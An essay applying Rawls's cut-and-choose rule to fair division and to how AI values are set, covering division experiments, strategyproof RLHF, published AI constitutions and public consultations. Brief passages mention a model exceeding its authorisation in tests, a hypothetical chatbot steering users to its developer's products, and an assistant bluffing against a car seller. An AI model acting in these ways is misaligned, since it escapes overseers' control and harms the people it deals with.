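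The dividers could have done much better. An appendix lists the tastes in each game, and in this one the divider's green stretches lay mostly to the left and the program's mostly to the right. By cutting well to the right, the divider could have kept all 120 of his points, and the program would still have taken the right-hand piece, worth 90 points to it. An honest cut gave the divider 60 and the program at least 110. So even in the last round, the average divider missed about a quarter of the points he could have had. An informed Dan made the same kind of gain with the chocolate, and here too both sides would have received more than half by their own measure.

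Many of the cuts were self-defeating. A divider would cut at some point, see the opponent take the right-hand piece, and then cut further to the left in a later round. An opponent who chose the right-hand piece when it was smaller would choose it again, so the divider was certain to get less. Only 32 of 132 participants avoided such cuts throughout. The other 100 wanted points, since points were worth money, but they didn't always see how to get them. Rawls's divider must want a large piece and also be able to work out which cut will get him one.

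A survey after the first experiment suggested that people like the rule anyway. Of the 131 participants who answered, 82 per cent called cut-and-choose fair or very fair, against 47 per cent for last diminisher and 43 per cent for a version of Dubins and Spanier's moving knife. These percentages come from an earlier draft. The journal version does not analyse the survey because participants may have guessed which answers the experimenters wanted. The experimenters had, for example, labelled the Selfridge–Conway procedure "Super Fair" on the screen, which they changed to "Double Knife" in their next experiment.

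The participants' envy is better evidence, because it is determined by the points. In cut-and-choose, a divider envies the chooser only if he cuts unequally by his own measure and the chooser takes the better piece, which happened in 4 to 7 per cent of cases. The rate was 16 to 28 per cent with Selfridge–Conway, a procedure that prevents envy if everyone is truthful. Kyropoulou and colleagues still found significantly less envy with the envy-free procedures than with those that guarantee only proportional shares, and they recommend Selfridge–Conway for practical use.

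But the experiment cannot show what happens when choosers have other motives, because the programs always took the piece that was worth more to them. They could not be polite or make a deal with the divider, and they never took the worse piece to punish someone who had exploited them. In 2019 the researchers ran a second experiment at the universities of Mannheim and Heidelberg, in which 114 people played against one another, and the main results were similar. Yet these participants could not talk to each other, and the experimenters again assigned the tastes and paid for points, which gave participants a reason to want the largest piece. Neither experiment measured how strong that wish is among people who know one another and are dividing something they care about.

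### Paying for fairness

Experiments on dividing money show that many people will give some up for the sake of fairness. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. If both players wanted only money, the responder would accept any offer above zero, so the proposer would offer as little as possible. According to *Cognitive process underlying ultimatum game*, most proposers offer 40 to 50 per cent, and responders tend to reject offers below 30 per cent. *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability* gives a higher threshold for rejection, about 40 per cent.

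In the ultimatum game, a proposer who offers 45 per cent may be generous, or he may only be afraid of a refusal. The responder's motive is clearer. When he turns down 25 dollars out of 100, he gives up that money to stop the proposer from getting 75.

In cut-and-choose, a chooser can punish a divider while giving up far less than a responder does in the ultimatum game. When Dan knew that Carl wanted only chocolate, he offered him 51 per cent of it in one piece and kept everything else. If Carl takes the other piece out of resentment, he loses only 0.02 of the cake's value to him, while Dan's share falls from 0.745 to 0.255. If Dan expects this, he has to offer Carl considerably more than 51 per cent of the chocolate. Resentment can therefore push an informed divider towards a more even split, but if Dan misjudges how much Carl will put up with, both of them lose. In the repeated game that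 Brânzei and Phillips analyse, the chooser also sometimes takes the worse piece, but he does so to keep the divider from learning his tastes. Responders in the ultimatum game often have nothing to gain later by refusing an offer.

People also care about equality when dividing things among others. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, discuss experiments by Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe in which people often judged fairness more by whether everyone was equally satisfied than by whether anyone envied anyone else. Hosseini and Khanna give an example in which one person values three objects at 45, 20 and 35, and another values them at 35, 40 and 25. If the first person takes the first object and the second takes the other two, they get 45 and 65. If the first person takes the third object, the second takes the first, and they throw the remaining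 one away, both get 35. Someone who cares only about equal satisfaction would choose the second division, although it leaves both people worse off.

Hosseini and Khanna gave problems of this kind to four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Unlike people, the models rarely chose the most equal division unless it was also envy-free. Newer models have since replaced these four, but the result points to a risk in letting an AI divide things on people's behalf, because it may not choose the division they consider fairest.

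These motives can also change. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught* describes an ultimatum game with offers ranging from 90:10 to 10:90, so some favoured the responder. As its title indicates, people exposed to others' preferences can learn to dislike inequality, even when it benefits them.

### People who train an AI for others

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023), Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool used the ultimatum game to test whether people behave differently when an AI will learn from their choices. In the first experiment, 213 people each responded to 24 offers of between 1 and 6 dollars out of 10. Each offer came either from an AI or, they were told, from another person. About half of the participants knew that their answers would train an AI that they would meet in a later session. That group rejected offers of 3 dollars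 or less more often than the others did.

The participants might have rejected unfair offers to get better ones for themselves later. So in a second experiment, with more than 330 people, the researchers told one group that only other people would face the AI they were training. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as those who expected to face the AI themselves. Both groups rejected more unfair offers than people who were not training an AI, and also more offers of 4 dollars, which the researchers had classed as fair.

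*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies in which people changed their behaviour to instil habits in an AI. The researchers concluded that developers are wrong to assume that AI learns from unbiased human behaviour. A developer who took the answers at face value would infer that these people prefer nothing to 2 dollars, although they would have taken the 2 dollars more often if they had not been training an AI.

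The evidence for a selfless motive has weaknesses. The stakes were tiny, since turning down 3 dollars cost a participant at most 15 cents, and only if that round was drawn for payment. The researchers did not say how the AI would learn. Some participants may have expected others to train an AI fairly for them in return. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool added that the experiment may simply have brought out a tendency to reject unfair offers, without much thought about the future. The changed behaviour also continued after participants learned that the training had stopped.

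Still, anyone designing a value-choice procedure should expect some participants to care how an AI treats strangers. Treiman and colleagues mention disputes about whether waiting time, age or urgency should count most in allocating donated kidneys. Someone with healthy kidneys can have firm views on that question without seeking a larger share for themselves.

### A divider who wants nothing for himself

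Choosing last does not restrain a person who wants to impose the same limits on everyone. Suppose Dan drafts three versions of the rules for a chatbot. Ben and Carl each pick one to use, and Dan has to use the third. Dan thinks drinking alcohol is wrong for everybody, himself included. His versions differ in tone and length, but under all of them the chatbot refuses to recommend a wine or explain how to brew beer, so he is content with whichever one is left.

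If Dan cuts the cake badly, he suffers, because every extra gram on somebody else's plate is a gram he cannot have. With the chatbot, Ben and Carl cannot take anything from him by choosing first. Choosing last deters Dan only if he could be left with an option he would hate, and he has not written one. This is because he is confident in his own values, not because he is dishonest or indifferent to other people's welfare, and he may think he is doing them a favour.

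Choosing last can still expose a hypocrite, such as a man who wants the chatbot to report other people's drinking to their employers but not his own. He would have to write at least one version he could bear to live with, and he could not be sure the others would leave it for him. But choosing last does nothing about people who would willingly submit to a bad rule themselves.

This is one difference between the choose-last rule and Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which Dan would not know that he objects to alcohol. When he chooses last, he still knows this and gives up only his choice of piece.

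A greedy participant is also easier to bargain with than one who thinks a rule is wrong for everyone. The others can offer the greedy participant some of their cake tomorrow in return for accepting a fair division today, but someone who objects to the rule itself may regard any such offer as a bribe.

### Misreporting for effect

Developers could collect everyone's opinions and combine them, so that no one person decides. But even people who seek nothing for themselves may misreport their opinions to influence the AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called labellers compare pairs of answers and say which is better. The developer uses these comparisons to estimate a reward, a number that measures how much people like an answer and guides the model's training.

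Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study labellers who care about how the trained model behaves. They represent each labeller's preferences as scores for the model's possible behaviours. The incentives are the same whether the scores reflect greed, religion or concern for kidney patients. A method is strategyproof if no labeller can get a model he likes better by misreporting his preferences, whatever the other labellers report.

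Earlier research found that standard RLHF in effect combines labellers' opinions by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option more points the higher people rank it. Suppose five labellers rank three ways for a chatbot to answer a medical question, and each labeller's first choice gets 2 points, the second 1 and the last 0. Three labellers rank referring the user to a doctor first, general advice second and refusing to answer last. The other two prefer advice, then referral, then refusal. If everyone ranks honestly, referral beats advice by 8 points to 7. But if those two falsely rank referral last, advice wins by 7 points to 6.

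| Option | Everyone honest | The two misreport | All five misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer to a doctor | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Give general advice | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Refuse to answer | 0 | 2 | 5 |

If the majority does the same and ranks advice last, referral wins again, but refusal, which all five labellers think is worst, comes a close second. If there were three labellers on each side and all of them misreported this way, every option would get 6 points, and a tie-break could give them a chatbot that refuses to answer.

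Newer methods try to take account of labellers' differing views. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that two of them are not strategyproof. In the worst case for one of these methods, a single labeller who strongly disagrees with everyone else can make the model almost arbitrarily bad for the group by feigning a strong preference about a feature that nobody, including him, cares about. For example, if the answers he favours happen to be the only ones with long introductions, he can steer the model towards them by pretending to love long introductions.

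Every strategyproof method gives poor results in some cases. The proof turns the training problem into an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow the same labeller or always choose between the same two options. Suppose there are ten labellers, and the method always follows the first. He values answer A at 1 and B at 0.99, while the other nine value A at 0 and B at 1. The method picks A, which gives an average satisfaction of 0.1, although B would have given 0.999. A method limited to two options can do just as badly, because both may be worthless to everybody. With k labellers, a strategyproof method can in the worst case achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible average.

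A good compromise depends on how strongly people feel, but anyone can exaggerate that. Zaire could likewise have raised his average share of the pie by demanding all of it. Suppose five people choose how cautious a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 100. Four of them want 20 and one wants 60. If they report honestly and take the average, they get 28. The fifth person can raise it to 36 by claiming to want 100, and the other four can then bring it back to 20 by claiming to want 0.

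If they take the median, the middle report of the five, the result is 20 whatever the fifth person says. If the other four disagreed among themselves and the median came out below 60, he could change it only by reporting a number below the median, which would move the result further from what he wants. So he has no reason to lie. But the median is the same whether he slightly prefers more caution or thinks that people will die without it.

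Kleine Buening and colleagues build a method on this idea. They estimate each labeller's reward from his comparisons, estimating cautiously where data are scarce, and take the median separately for each feature of the model's answers. A labeller can still gain a little by lying, because the estimates are uncertain, but the limit on his gain roughly halves when the number of comparisons quadruples. The guarantee depends on a developer being able to set the features independently, which may be hard in practice, as OpenAI's trouble with persistence and permissions suggests.

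Other researchers have suggested paying labellers in a way that makes honesty profitable, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments often impractical. Money would also do little to sway someone who thinks that lives depend on the model's answers, and participants in Treiman's experiments gave up money, if only a few cents, to influence an AI.

People may be dishonest even when a method rewards honesty. Kyropoulou and colleagues cite several experiments in which people tried to manipulate procedures even though they provably could not gain by it. Some people also enjoy doing damage. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Treiman and colleagues recall that Microsoft had to shut it down within 16 hours. A median would limit what such users can do only while they are a minority of the participants.

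### Is self-interest needed at all?

Self-interest matters in Rawls's example because it lets people get a fair result from a divider they don't trust. The rule that the divider chooses last replaces trust with an incentive, and that incentive must fit people's actual motives.

A fair-minded participant doesn't need the incentive. In the earlier example, one person wants the chatbot's caution set at 60 while the others want 20. If he thinks everyone's opinion should count equally, he will regard 28 as the right result, and he gets it by honestly reporting 60. Exaggerating would give him more than an equal say, which he thinks is unfair. His wish for a fair result leads him to report honestly, just as greed leads Dan to cut equally.

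His honesty depends on what he believes about the others. If he suspects that the other four will report 0 instead of 20, an honest report of 60 would give an average of only 12. He would have to claim 140 to bring it back to 28, and the scale stops at 100. So even a fair-minded person may start to exaggerate, and others who notice may do the same. A procedure that relies on greed is more robust in this respect, because Dan's equal cut guarantees him his share however badly the choosers behave.

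Discussion may help people trust one another. A labeller working alone can mark refusal as better than referral with one click. In a meeting he would have to explain why sick people should get no answer, perhaps to someone who had just heard him say the opposite. Discussion can also change what people want, which a procedure that only adds up their reports cannot do. The man who asked for 60 may learn that the others have seen overcautious advice do harm, and decide that 30 is enough.

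But good faith does not guarantee agreement. The Dan who objects to alcohol may argue honestly, listen carefully and still want a ban for everyone. A skilful speaker can also offer reasons that he doesn't believe. Still, in the Essex survey, 48 per cent of participants would rather have bargained directly with the other players than used any of the procedures, while 29 per cent preferred a procedure. Participants seemed to think that bargaining would help whoever had received the worst piece. No one tested this, and Kyropoulou and colleagues list a comparison with face-to-face bargaining among the experiments still to do.

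How far designers should rely on good faith probably depends on the setting. When a dozen people meet for several weekends, they can notice if one of them is exaggerating, and those who want a fair result can ask him to explain himself. A company that collects clicks from thousands of strangers can't do this, so it has to consider what each of them could gain by lying. Greed doesn't prevent lying in that setting either, because a labeller who wants the model to favour his own business has the same reason to misreport as one who wants it to save his neighbours' souls.

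## Can those who set an AI's values be made to choose last?

When Dan has to choose last, he suffers from his own uneven cutting, because he eats from the same cake and somebody else decides which piece he gets. An AI developer is the obvious counterpart of the divider, since it writes the document and trains the model, but it is much less clear that anyone can make the developer take the worst part of what it has made.

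### What a developer loses by dividing badly

The staff of AI companies use their own models, so some of the models' faults affect them as well as everyone else. The comparison with cake-cutting holds best for faults that hurt whoever runs the model. If a model exceeds its authorisation, as GPT-6.1 Astra did in OpenAI's tests, its developer is among the first at risk.

The likeness fails when a fault benefits the company. Suppose a chatbot steers people towards its developer's other products, costing each user £1 a year and earning the developer £1 million from a million customers. The developer's 2,000 employees also use the chatbot and lose £2,000 between them. They bear only about 0.2 per cent of the harm, whereas Dan bears the whole loss when he cuts the cake 60/40.

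A developer can also use a different model from the one it sells. Anthropic says in *Claude's Constitution* that it wrote the document for its general-access models, and that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. This may be reasonable, since a narrow technical task can call for different rules. But a developer that can use another model has less reason to worry about the values of the one it sells, just as a divider who can get cake elsewhere has less reason to worry about the last slice.

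Customers who can leave for a competitor are more like Rawls's choosers. They pick first, and a developer whose values they dislike is left with a model that nobody pays for. But while Dan, who takes the last slice of cake, loses something from any uneven cut, the developer loses only if enough customers leave. Suppose it makes a profit of £5 a month on each subscriber, and the steering brings in another £1 from each one who stays. The developer gains as long as fewer than one in six leave, because five-sixths of the subscribers at £6 bring in as much as all of them at £5.

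Ben can also see both slices before he picks, whereas a subscriber sees only his own conversations, which tell him little about how a chatbot treats everyone else. Publishing the rules helps customers compare what companies are aiming for, although models don't always follow those rules. When Anthropic announced its constitution in January 2026, it argued that publication lets people tell intended from unintended behaviour and make informed choices. But a chatbot that flatters people may attract more of them, and if every company makes the same choice about some value, a customer who objects to it can't switch to a company that chose differently.

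People who never chose the model have no such protection. When an employer buys a program that sorts job applications, the applicants must accept whatever rules its developer gave it. Competition can even make things worse for outsiders. Suppose an assistant that bluffs when it haggles over a used car gains its user £50 and costs the other party £60. Customers will prefer the developer that allows bluffing. They pick first and take what is best for them, just as Rawls's choosers do, but the loss falls on the other party, who had no say in the choice.

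Legislators could close part of this gap by making developers pay for the damage their models do. Users would pay at most £50 for an assistant that bluffs, so a developer that owed the other party £60 for each bluff would forbid bluffing. But a court has to trace a loss and put a price on it, which is easier for a car deal than for a slanted account of an election that a chatbot gives to millions of people. Damages also would not sway drafters who are sure their rule is right for everyone.

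### A regulator who picks first

United Nations University's *Cutting the Cake of AI Governance*, a March 2026 article by its rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, applies cut-and-choose to AI firms. Marwala notes that firms know more about their models than regulators do and may hide the risks. He casts the developer as the divider, which must disclose its training data, possible biases, safety limitations and operational risks, and suggest how to test the system. The regulator then chooses the tests, the audits or the limits on use. Marwala expects developers to be honest from the start, because they know that the regulator will pick the strictest available tests and that understating a risk makes tighter oversight more likely.

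It is harder to say what the developer and the regulator divide. The developer offers a range of tests, the regulator picks one, and the developer has to undergo it. The proposal keeps the order of moves from cut-and-choose, but it has no leftover piece for the developer to keep, and Dan cuts fairly because he gets the leftover piece.

Dan's two slices also add up to the whole cake, so he can't make one smaller without making the other bigger. A developer's list of options has no fixed total. Suppose the developer wants a limit of five serious failures in 10,000 uses. If it offers the regulator limits of one, three and five, the regulator picks the limit of one. If it offers five, seven and ten, the regulator picks five, as the developer wanted.

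A regulator could go beyond the list, and Marwala writes that regulators can choose tests independently. The developer's incentive to be honest then depends on how likely the regulator is to discover a hidden risk. If hiding it saves £10 million and the regulator has a one-in-four chance of finding out, the penalty has to exceed £40 million for honesty to be cheaper on average. This is ordinary enforcement, which Marwala hoped to rely on less. He also mentions that firms might move development to countries with less oversight, an option Dan does not have.

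Marwala takes it as clear that AI should be safe, transparent and trustworthy, and asks how to make firms disclose the risks they know about. He does not ask who should decide whether a chatbot gives medical advice freely or refers people to a doctor. When the cake example is applied to disclosure, there is at least a standard for judging what firms disclose, since a firm's statement about its model's failure rate is true or false. A regulator choosing between drafts of an AI's values would first need a view about which values were better, and the firm could write every draft to suit itself.

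### The veil and the enemy

If nobody can make a developer take the worst outcome, it might still draft an AI's values as though it did not know which outcome it would get. This is Rawls's veil of ignorance. In *How can we build human values into AI?*, Gabriel and McKee (2023) explain it with a birthday party where the host asks a friend to cut the cake without saying which slice the friend will get.

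Assigning the slices at random does not have the same effect as making the cutter choose last. Suppose the friend cuts a 400-gram cake into slices of 130, 110, 90 and 70 grams and gets one at random. On average he gets 100 grams, the same as with equal slices. The average would still be 100 if he left the cake whole and three of the four people got nothing. A friend who cares only about his average therefore has no reason to cut equally, but one who dislikes risk does. If his pleasure grows with the square root of his slice, the uneven cut is worth as much to him as a certain 98.7 grams, a loss of 1.3 grams. If he had to choose last, he would get the 70-gram slice, 30 grams less than an equal slice.

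Rawls gives a harsher version of this thought in section 26 of *A Theory of Justice*, where he writes that his two principles are those a person would choose for a society "in which his enemy is to assign him his place". An enemy would give the friend the 70-gram slice. Three guests who pick before him and want as much cake as they can get would leave him the same slice. Choosing last therefore puts a divider in the same position as someone whose enemy assigns his place, even though nobody wishes him harm.

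Rawls makes the remark to explain the maximin rule, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. In his illustration, one decision brings −700, 800 or 1,200 dollars depending on circumstances, another −800, 700 or 1,400, and a third −500, 600 or 800. Maximin selects the third, whose worst outcome is a loss of 500 dollars. Someone who thought all the circumstances equally likely would reject it, because it averages 300 dollars and the others about 433 each.

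Rawls does not ask the people behind the veil to believe that an enemy will assign their places, since he writes that they should not reason from false premises. He also thinks maximin is a poor guide to most uncertain choices. It suits those in which people cannot estimate the likelihoods, care little for gains above a minimum they can secure, and risk an outcome they could hardly accept. A rule on whether an AI may help a government track its critics plausibly fits that description, but a rule on how long a chatbot's answers should be does not.

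Imagining that an enemy will assign his place in society helps a drafter because the enemy would look for the place he forgot. People behind the veil rarely consider that they might turn out to be a cow, according to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). An engineer who imagines being a random member of society may picture somebody asking a chatbot for recipes, whereas an enemy would make him a cow, or a job applicant whom the program rejects in a second.

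An engineer who tries to reason behind a veil of ignorance still knows who he is. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) calls deciding behind a veil "a purely imaginary condition", and Neuman points out that a wealthy person who reasons this way still has a lifetime's experience of being wealthy. Rawls himself warns against confusing the motives of the people in his thought experiment with those of people in everyday life, who know their own situation and can exploit it.

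The difference matters most when other people don't trust the drafter, because they can watch Dan take the last slice but can't see whether a drafter has put his own interests out of his mind.

### An experiment with real ignorance

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, found a way to make the ignorance real. Most of them worked at DeepMind, and they told PsyPost (*DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance*, 2023) that working at an AI company had shown them how developers build values into technology without stating them. They recruited 2,508 people online and analysed data from 2,101 after exclusions.

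Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, for a bonus that grew with the harvest. Participants were randomly assigned to fields where trees grew densely or sparsely. Each then chose the principle an AI assistant would follow in helping the group. It could collect as many trees as possible, mainly by working in the dense fields, or collect trees for the most disadvantaged players. About half the participants knew their field when they chose, while the rest, behind the veil, learned it only afterwards.

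| Study | Participants | What was different | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off, veil against no veil (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version, described in words and charts | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of the basic version | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game with a figure to steer | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
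| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant difference |

An odds ratio of 2.6 means that the odds of choosing the principle that helps the worst-off were 2.6 times as high behind the veil. For example, if 40 per cent of people chose that principle when they knew their field, about 63 per cent would choose it when they didn't.

Gabriel and McKee wrote that the pattern appeared in all five variations, but the paper reports no significant effect in the fifth, where participants saw charts of the outcomes without any description of the principles. That variation had only 235 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. But if the missing descriptions do explain the difference, whoever words the descriptions has some power over the choice, and the phrase "the players who are most disadvantaged" invites sympathy.

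The researchers also asked people why they had chosen as they did. In study 1, references to fairness accounted for 51.2 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, by a standard statistical measure, and attitudes to risk for 6.5 per cent. This suggests that the veil did more than make people cautious about their own bonus. But people gave their reasons after choosing, and those who had just helped the worst-off would probably describe their choice as fair.

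The researchers then gave each participant a new field at random and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In study 2, 66 per cent of those who had chosen to help the worst-off behind the veil kept that principle when it would now leave them worse off, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their field. People who had chosen the biggest total harvest were no more likely to keep their principle with the veil (29 per cent) than without it (33 per cent). The extra round was hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by keeping their principle.

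The main experiment came closer to a real loss because participants believed that their bonus depended on the harvest. The bonus was small, however, and in study 1 the researchers paid everyone the full £1.50 in the end. In most of the studies, participants also believed they were playing with people, but the other three players were computer programs. In Nautilus, the researchers called the work "only a proof of concept" with a relatively small number of online participants in Britain.

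The experimenters could keep each participant's field secret until he had chosen, but nobody can hide an AI developer's position from it, because its staff know which company they work for and how it earns its money. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that future experiments test whether people choose differently when one of the parties appears to own the AI.

Developers do share some real ignorance about the future. Suppose two firms each think they have an even chance of building the stronger model. If the stronger firm stands to gain 6 and the weaker one to lose 10, each loses 2 on average, so both have reason to agree now on limits for whichever wins. That reason disappears once one of them is clearly ahead. Such an agreement would also protect only the firms, since neither expects to end up as a job applicant.

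The harvesting game offered only two principles and one kind of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel had thought it likely that people behind the veil would choose different principles for different forms of AI. An older experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer suggests that people like a mixture of principles. Groups who did not know which income class they would fall into tended to agree on maximising total income while guaranteeing a minimum for the worst-off.

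Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's study with groups of AI agents instead of people. The agents favoured the same mixture and settled on it more uniformly than the human groups had. Their judgements varied significantly with the underlying model and with the language of the text that assigned each agent its character. A developer that consulted such agents instead of the public could therefore influence the result by choosing the model and the language.

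### A constitution written by a company

In practice, the company that builds a model usually drafts the model's values. Anthropic published the current constitution for its Claude models on 21 January 2026, and the author list of Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) consists of named people, "several Claude models" and many unnamed contributors. Fifteen outsiders helped review it, and Willison (2026) noticed that two of them were Catholic clergy. The company also drew on experts in law, psychology and philosophy, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. The acknowledgements thank the reviewers for their feedback but give no sign that any of them could have stopped publication.

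Anthropic made the decision, and it describes the document as the "final authority" on its vision for Claude. It expects to revise the text as its understanding improves. Zvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, notes that the company did not specify who is in charge of changes or must approve them. He thinks it is too early to make amendments difficult, but he would like Anthropic to promise that it will always consult Amanda Askell, one of the lead authors, and the latest Claude Opus model, and will publicly announce if it overrides either. Even that promise would give a say only to a company employee and a model the company trained.

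Other people can read the document and object to it. Joe Carlsmith, the other lead author, gave a talk on writing AI constitutions at Yale Law School in March 2026, speaking for himself, and took questions (Carlsmith 2026, *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*). The audience lacked what Mushkani calls "procedural standing", which people have if they can influence, contest, revise, veto or appeal decisions about a system, and not merely supply data to it. He adds that disclosure alone does not transfer authority. Critics may well persuade Anthropic to change a clause, but the company decides whether to make the change.

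A defender could reply that a good constitution does not need anyone's vote, but somebody still has to judge whether it is good. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) proposes criteria for judging AI constitutions on their content, including whether the principles are free of contradictions, whether an AI can act on them, and whether a pluralistic community could reasonably accept the whole, even if some members did not endorse it. A company could do well on all of these without letting the community refuse anything. If the company itself judges what the community could reasonably accept, it is like the person who cuts the cake also deciding whether the slices are fair.

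### Asking the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried a more open procedure. They asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants voted on a list of statements and could add their own. Researchers then removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, rewrote the popular ones as principles, and trained an experimental model on them. Mushkani cites this work, called Collective Constitutional AI, as one of several concrete ways to gather diverse views.

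These participants could propose rules and vote down other people's, which gave them more power than the reviewers of 2026 had. But the organisers decided whom to invite, which statements to start with and how to combine the votes, and Anthropic had not committed to using the result in its products. When the company released the Claude 3 models in 2024, it reported adding a principle on respect for disability rights that came from the project.

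OpenAI had already written its Model Spec when it began its 2025 consultation. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge possible answers from its models and compared their judgements with the Spec. It then changed the document in some of the places where the two disagreed and declined to make other changes. Mushkani draws on earlier research warning that participation becomes a token gesture when organisers consult people after making the main decisions. OpenAI's survey was more than a gesture because it led to changes, but OpenAI decided which disagreements would lead to them.

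| Procedure | Who proposed | Who could reject | Who decided | Who lives with the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rawls's cake | The divider | Each chooser, who can pass over any slice but one | The choosers, in turn | Everyone at the table, with the divider getting what is left |
| Claude's constitution, 2026 | Anthropic's staff, with advice from outsiders and Claude models | Nobody outside Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's users and staff, and people affected by what users do |
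| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Participants and organisers | Participants, one statement at a time | The organisers, guided by the votes | Hardly anyone at first, then users of Claude 3 for one principle |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | OpenAI, with participants' judgements as evidence | Nobody outside OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI's users and staff, and people affected by what users do |

### What happens after a refusal

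Harrington wanted a senate to propose and the people's assembly to decide. A public body that could reject a developer's document would work in much the same way, and its power would depend on what happened after a rejection.

Suppose a developer and a public body must settle how cautious a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 100. The developer wants 20, and the median member of the body wants 60. If rejecting the developer's proposal leaves in force an old document that sets caution at 10, a majority will accept 20, because it is closer to 60 than 10 is. If rejecting it instead brings in a text by the body's own advisers that sets caution at 55, a majority will refuse anything below 55, and the developer can do no better than propose 55.

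The closest equivalent to getting the last slice would be a ban on releasing the model until the body approves its values. The developer would then lose revenue until the body accepted its proposal. But the public would go without the model too, and a body that badly wanted it might accept 20 after all. In the ultimatum game, people often turn down a low offer even though it costs them money. A developer that expected the body to do the same would have to move closer to 60.

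## What if the good cannot be divided?

The choose-last rule relies on two properties of cake. First, the divider can cut it anywhere without spoiling it, so half the cake is worth half as much as the whole to someone who cares only about size. Second, nobody else can eat a piece that one person has eaten. If the men were sharing a song, each of them could hear all of it, and Dan would lose nothing by choosing last.

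Economists write this difference as two equations. Let X be the total amount of a good and x₁ to xₙ the amounts that n people get. With cake, the amounts add up to the total, so X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. With a pure public good, everyone gets the total, so X = x₁ = x₂ = … = xₙ. In Econlib's *Which Goods Should Be Public*, a chapter that Rawls cites, James Buchanan places all other goods between these extremes. An heirloom, like a piece of cake, can belong to only one person, but it can't be cut up. The rules that an AI model follows usually lack both properties that the choose-last rule needs.

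### An heirloom

Suppose Dan, Ben and Carl inherit their grandmother's clock. It is worth £900 to each of them, and its loose parts are worth £30 in total. Dan has to divide it and choose last. If he leaves the clock whole, Ben takes it and Dan gets nothing. If he takes it apart and makes three heaps worth £10 each, he gets £10. A greedy divider therefore destroys the clock. The three men get equal shares, as Rawls's standard requires, but those shares are together worth £870 less than the whole clock.

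If they agree to keep the clock whole, one of them gets it and the other two get nothing, which is less than a third by anyone's valuation. *Approximation Algorithms for Maximin Fair Division* (2017) uses a similar example, with one object and two people, to show that the person without the object will always envy the other. *An Improved Approximation Algorithm for Maximin Shares* (2019) uses a single object to show that no procedure can guarantee either a proportional or an envy-free division.

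Theorists have responded by weakening the standard. The economist Eric Budish introduced one replacement, which applies the choose-last rule hypothetically. A person's maximin share is the most he could be sure of getting if he sorted the objects into one bundle per person and then, as *The Fair Division of Hereditary Set Systems* (2018) puts it, got "the last choice of bundle". A division is maximin fair if everyone gets at least his own maximin share. Suppose Dan and Ben are sharing four objects that Dan values at 60, 40, 30 and 20. Dan's best plan is to put 60 with 20 and 40 with 30, which guarantees him 70. Half of the total is 75, so he loses only 5 because the objects cannot be divided.

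If the clock is the only good, every man's maximin share is zero, because the last chooser gets an empty pile. Giving the clock to any of them is therefore maximin fair. *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2022) also surveys another weakened standard, envy-freeness up to any good. A division meets this standard if no one would still envy another person's bundle, whichever single object were removed from it. If Ben has the clock, removing it leaves nothing to envy, so this standard allows any result too. Both standards are useful for sharing out the contents of a house, but neither helps decide who should get a single heirloom.

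### Money, chances and turns

MacTutor's *Knaster* gives the example of three children who inherit the family home, which is harder to divide than money. Bronisław Knaster, co-inventor of the last-diminisher procedure, proposed in 1945 that the heirs bid for the house and the winner compensate the rest.

Macmillan's *The Knaster Inheritance Procedure* gives an example in which four heirs bid for a house. Bob bids $120,000, Carol $200,000, Ted $140,000 and Alice $180,000. Carol gets the house as the highest bidder. Her fair share is a quarter of what she thinks it is worth, so she pays the other three-quarters, $150,000, into a kitty. Each of the others then takes out a quarter of their own bid: $30,000 for Bob, $35,000 for Ted and $45,000 for Alice. The four split the remaining $40,000 equally. Bob ends up with $40,000, Ted with $45,000 and Alice with $55,000, while Carol gets a house she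 values at $200,000 for a net payment of $140,000.

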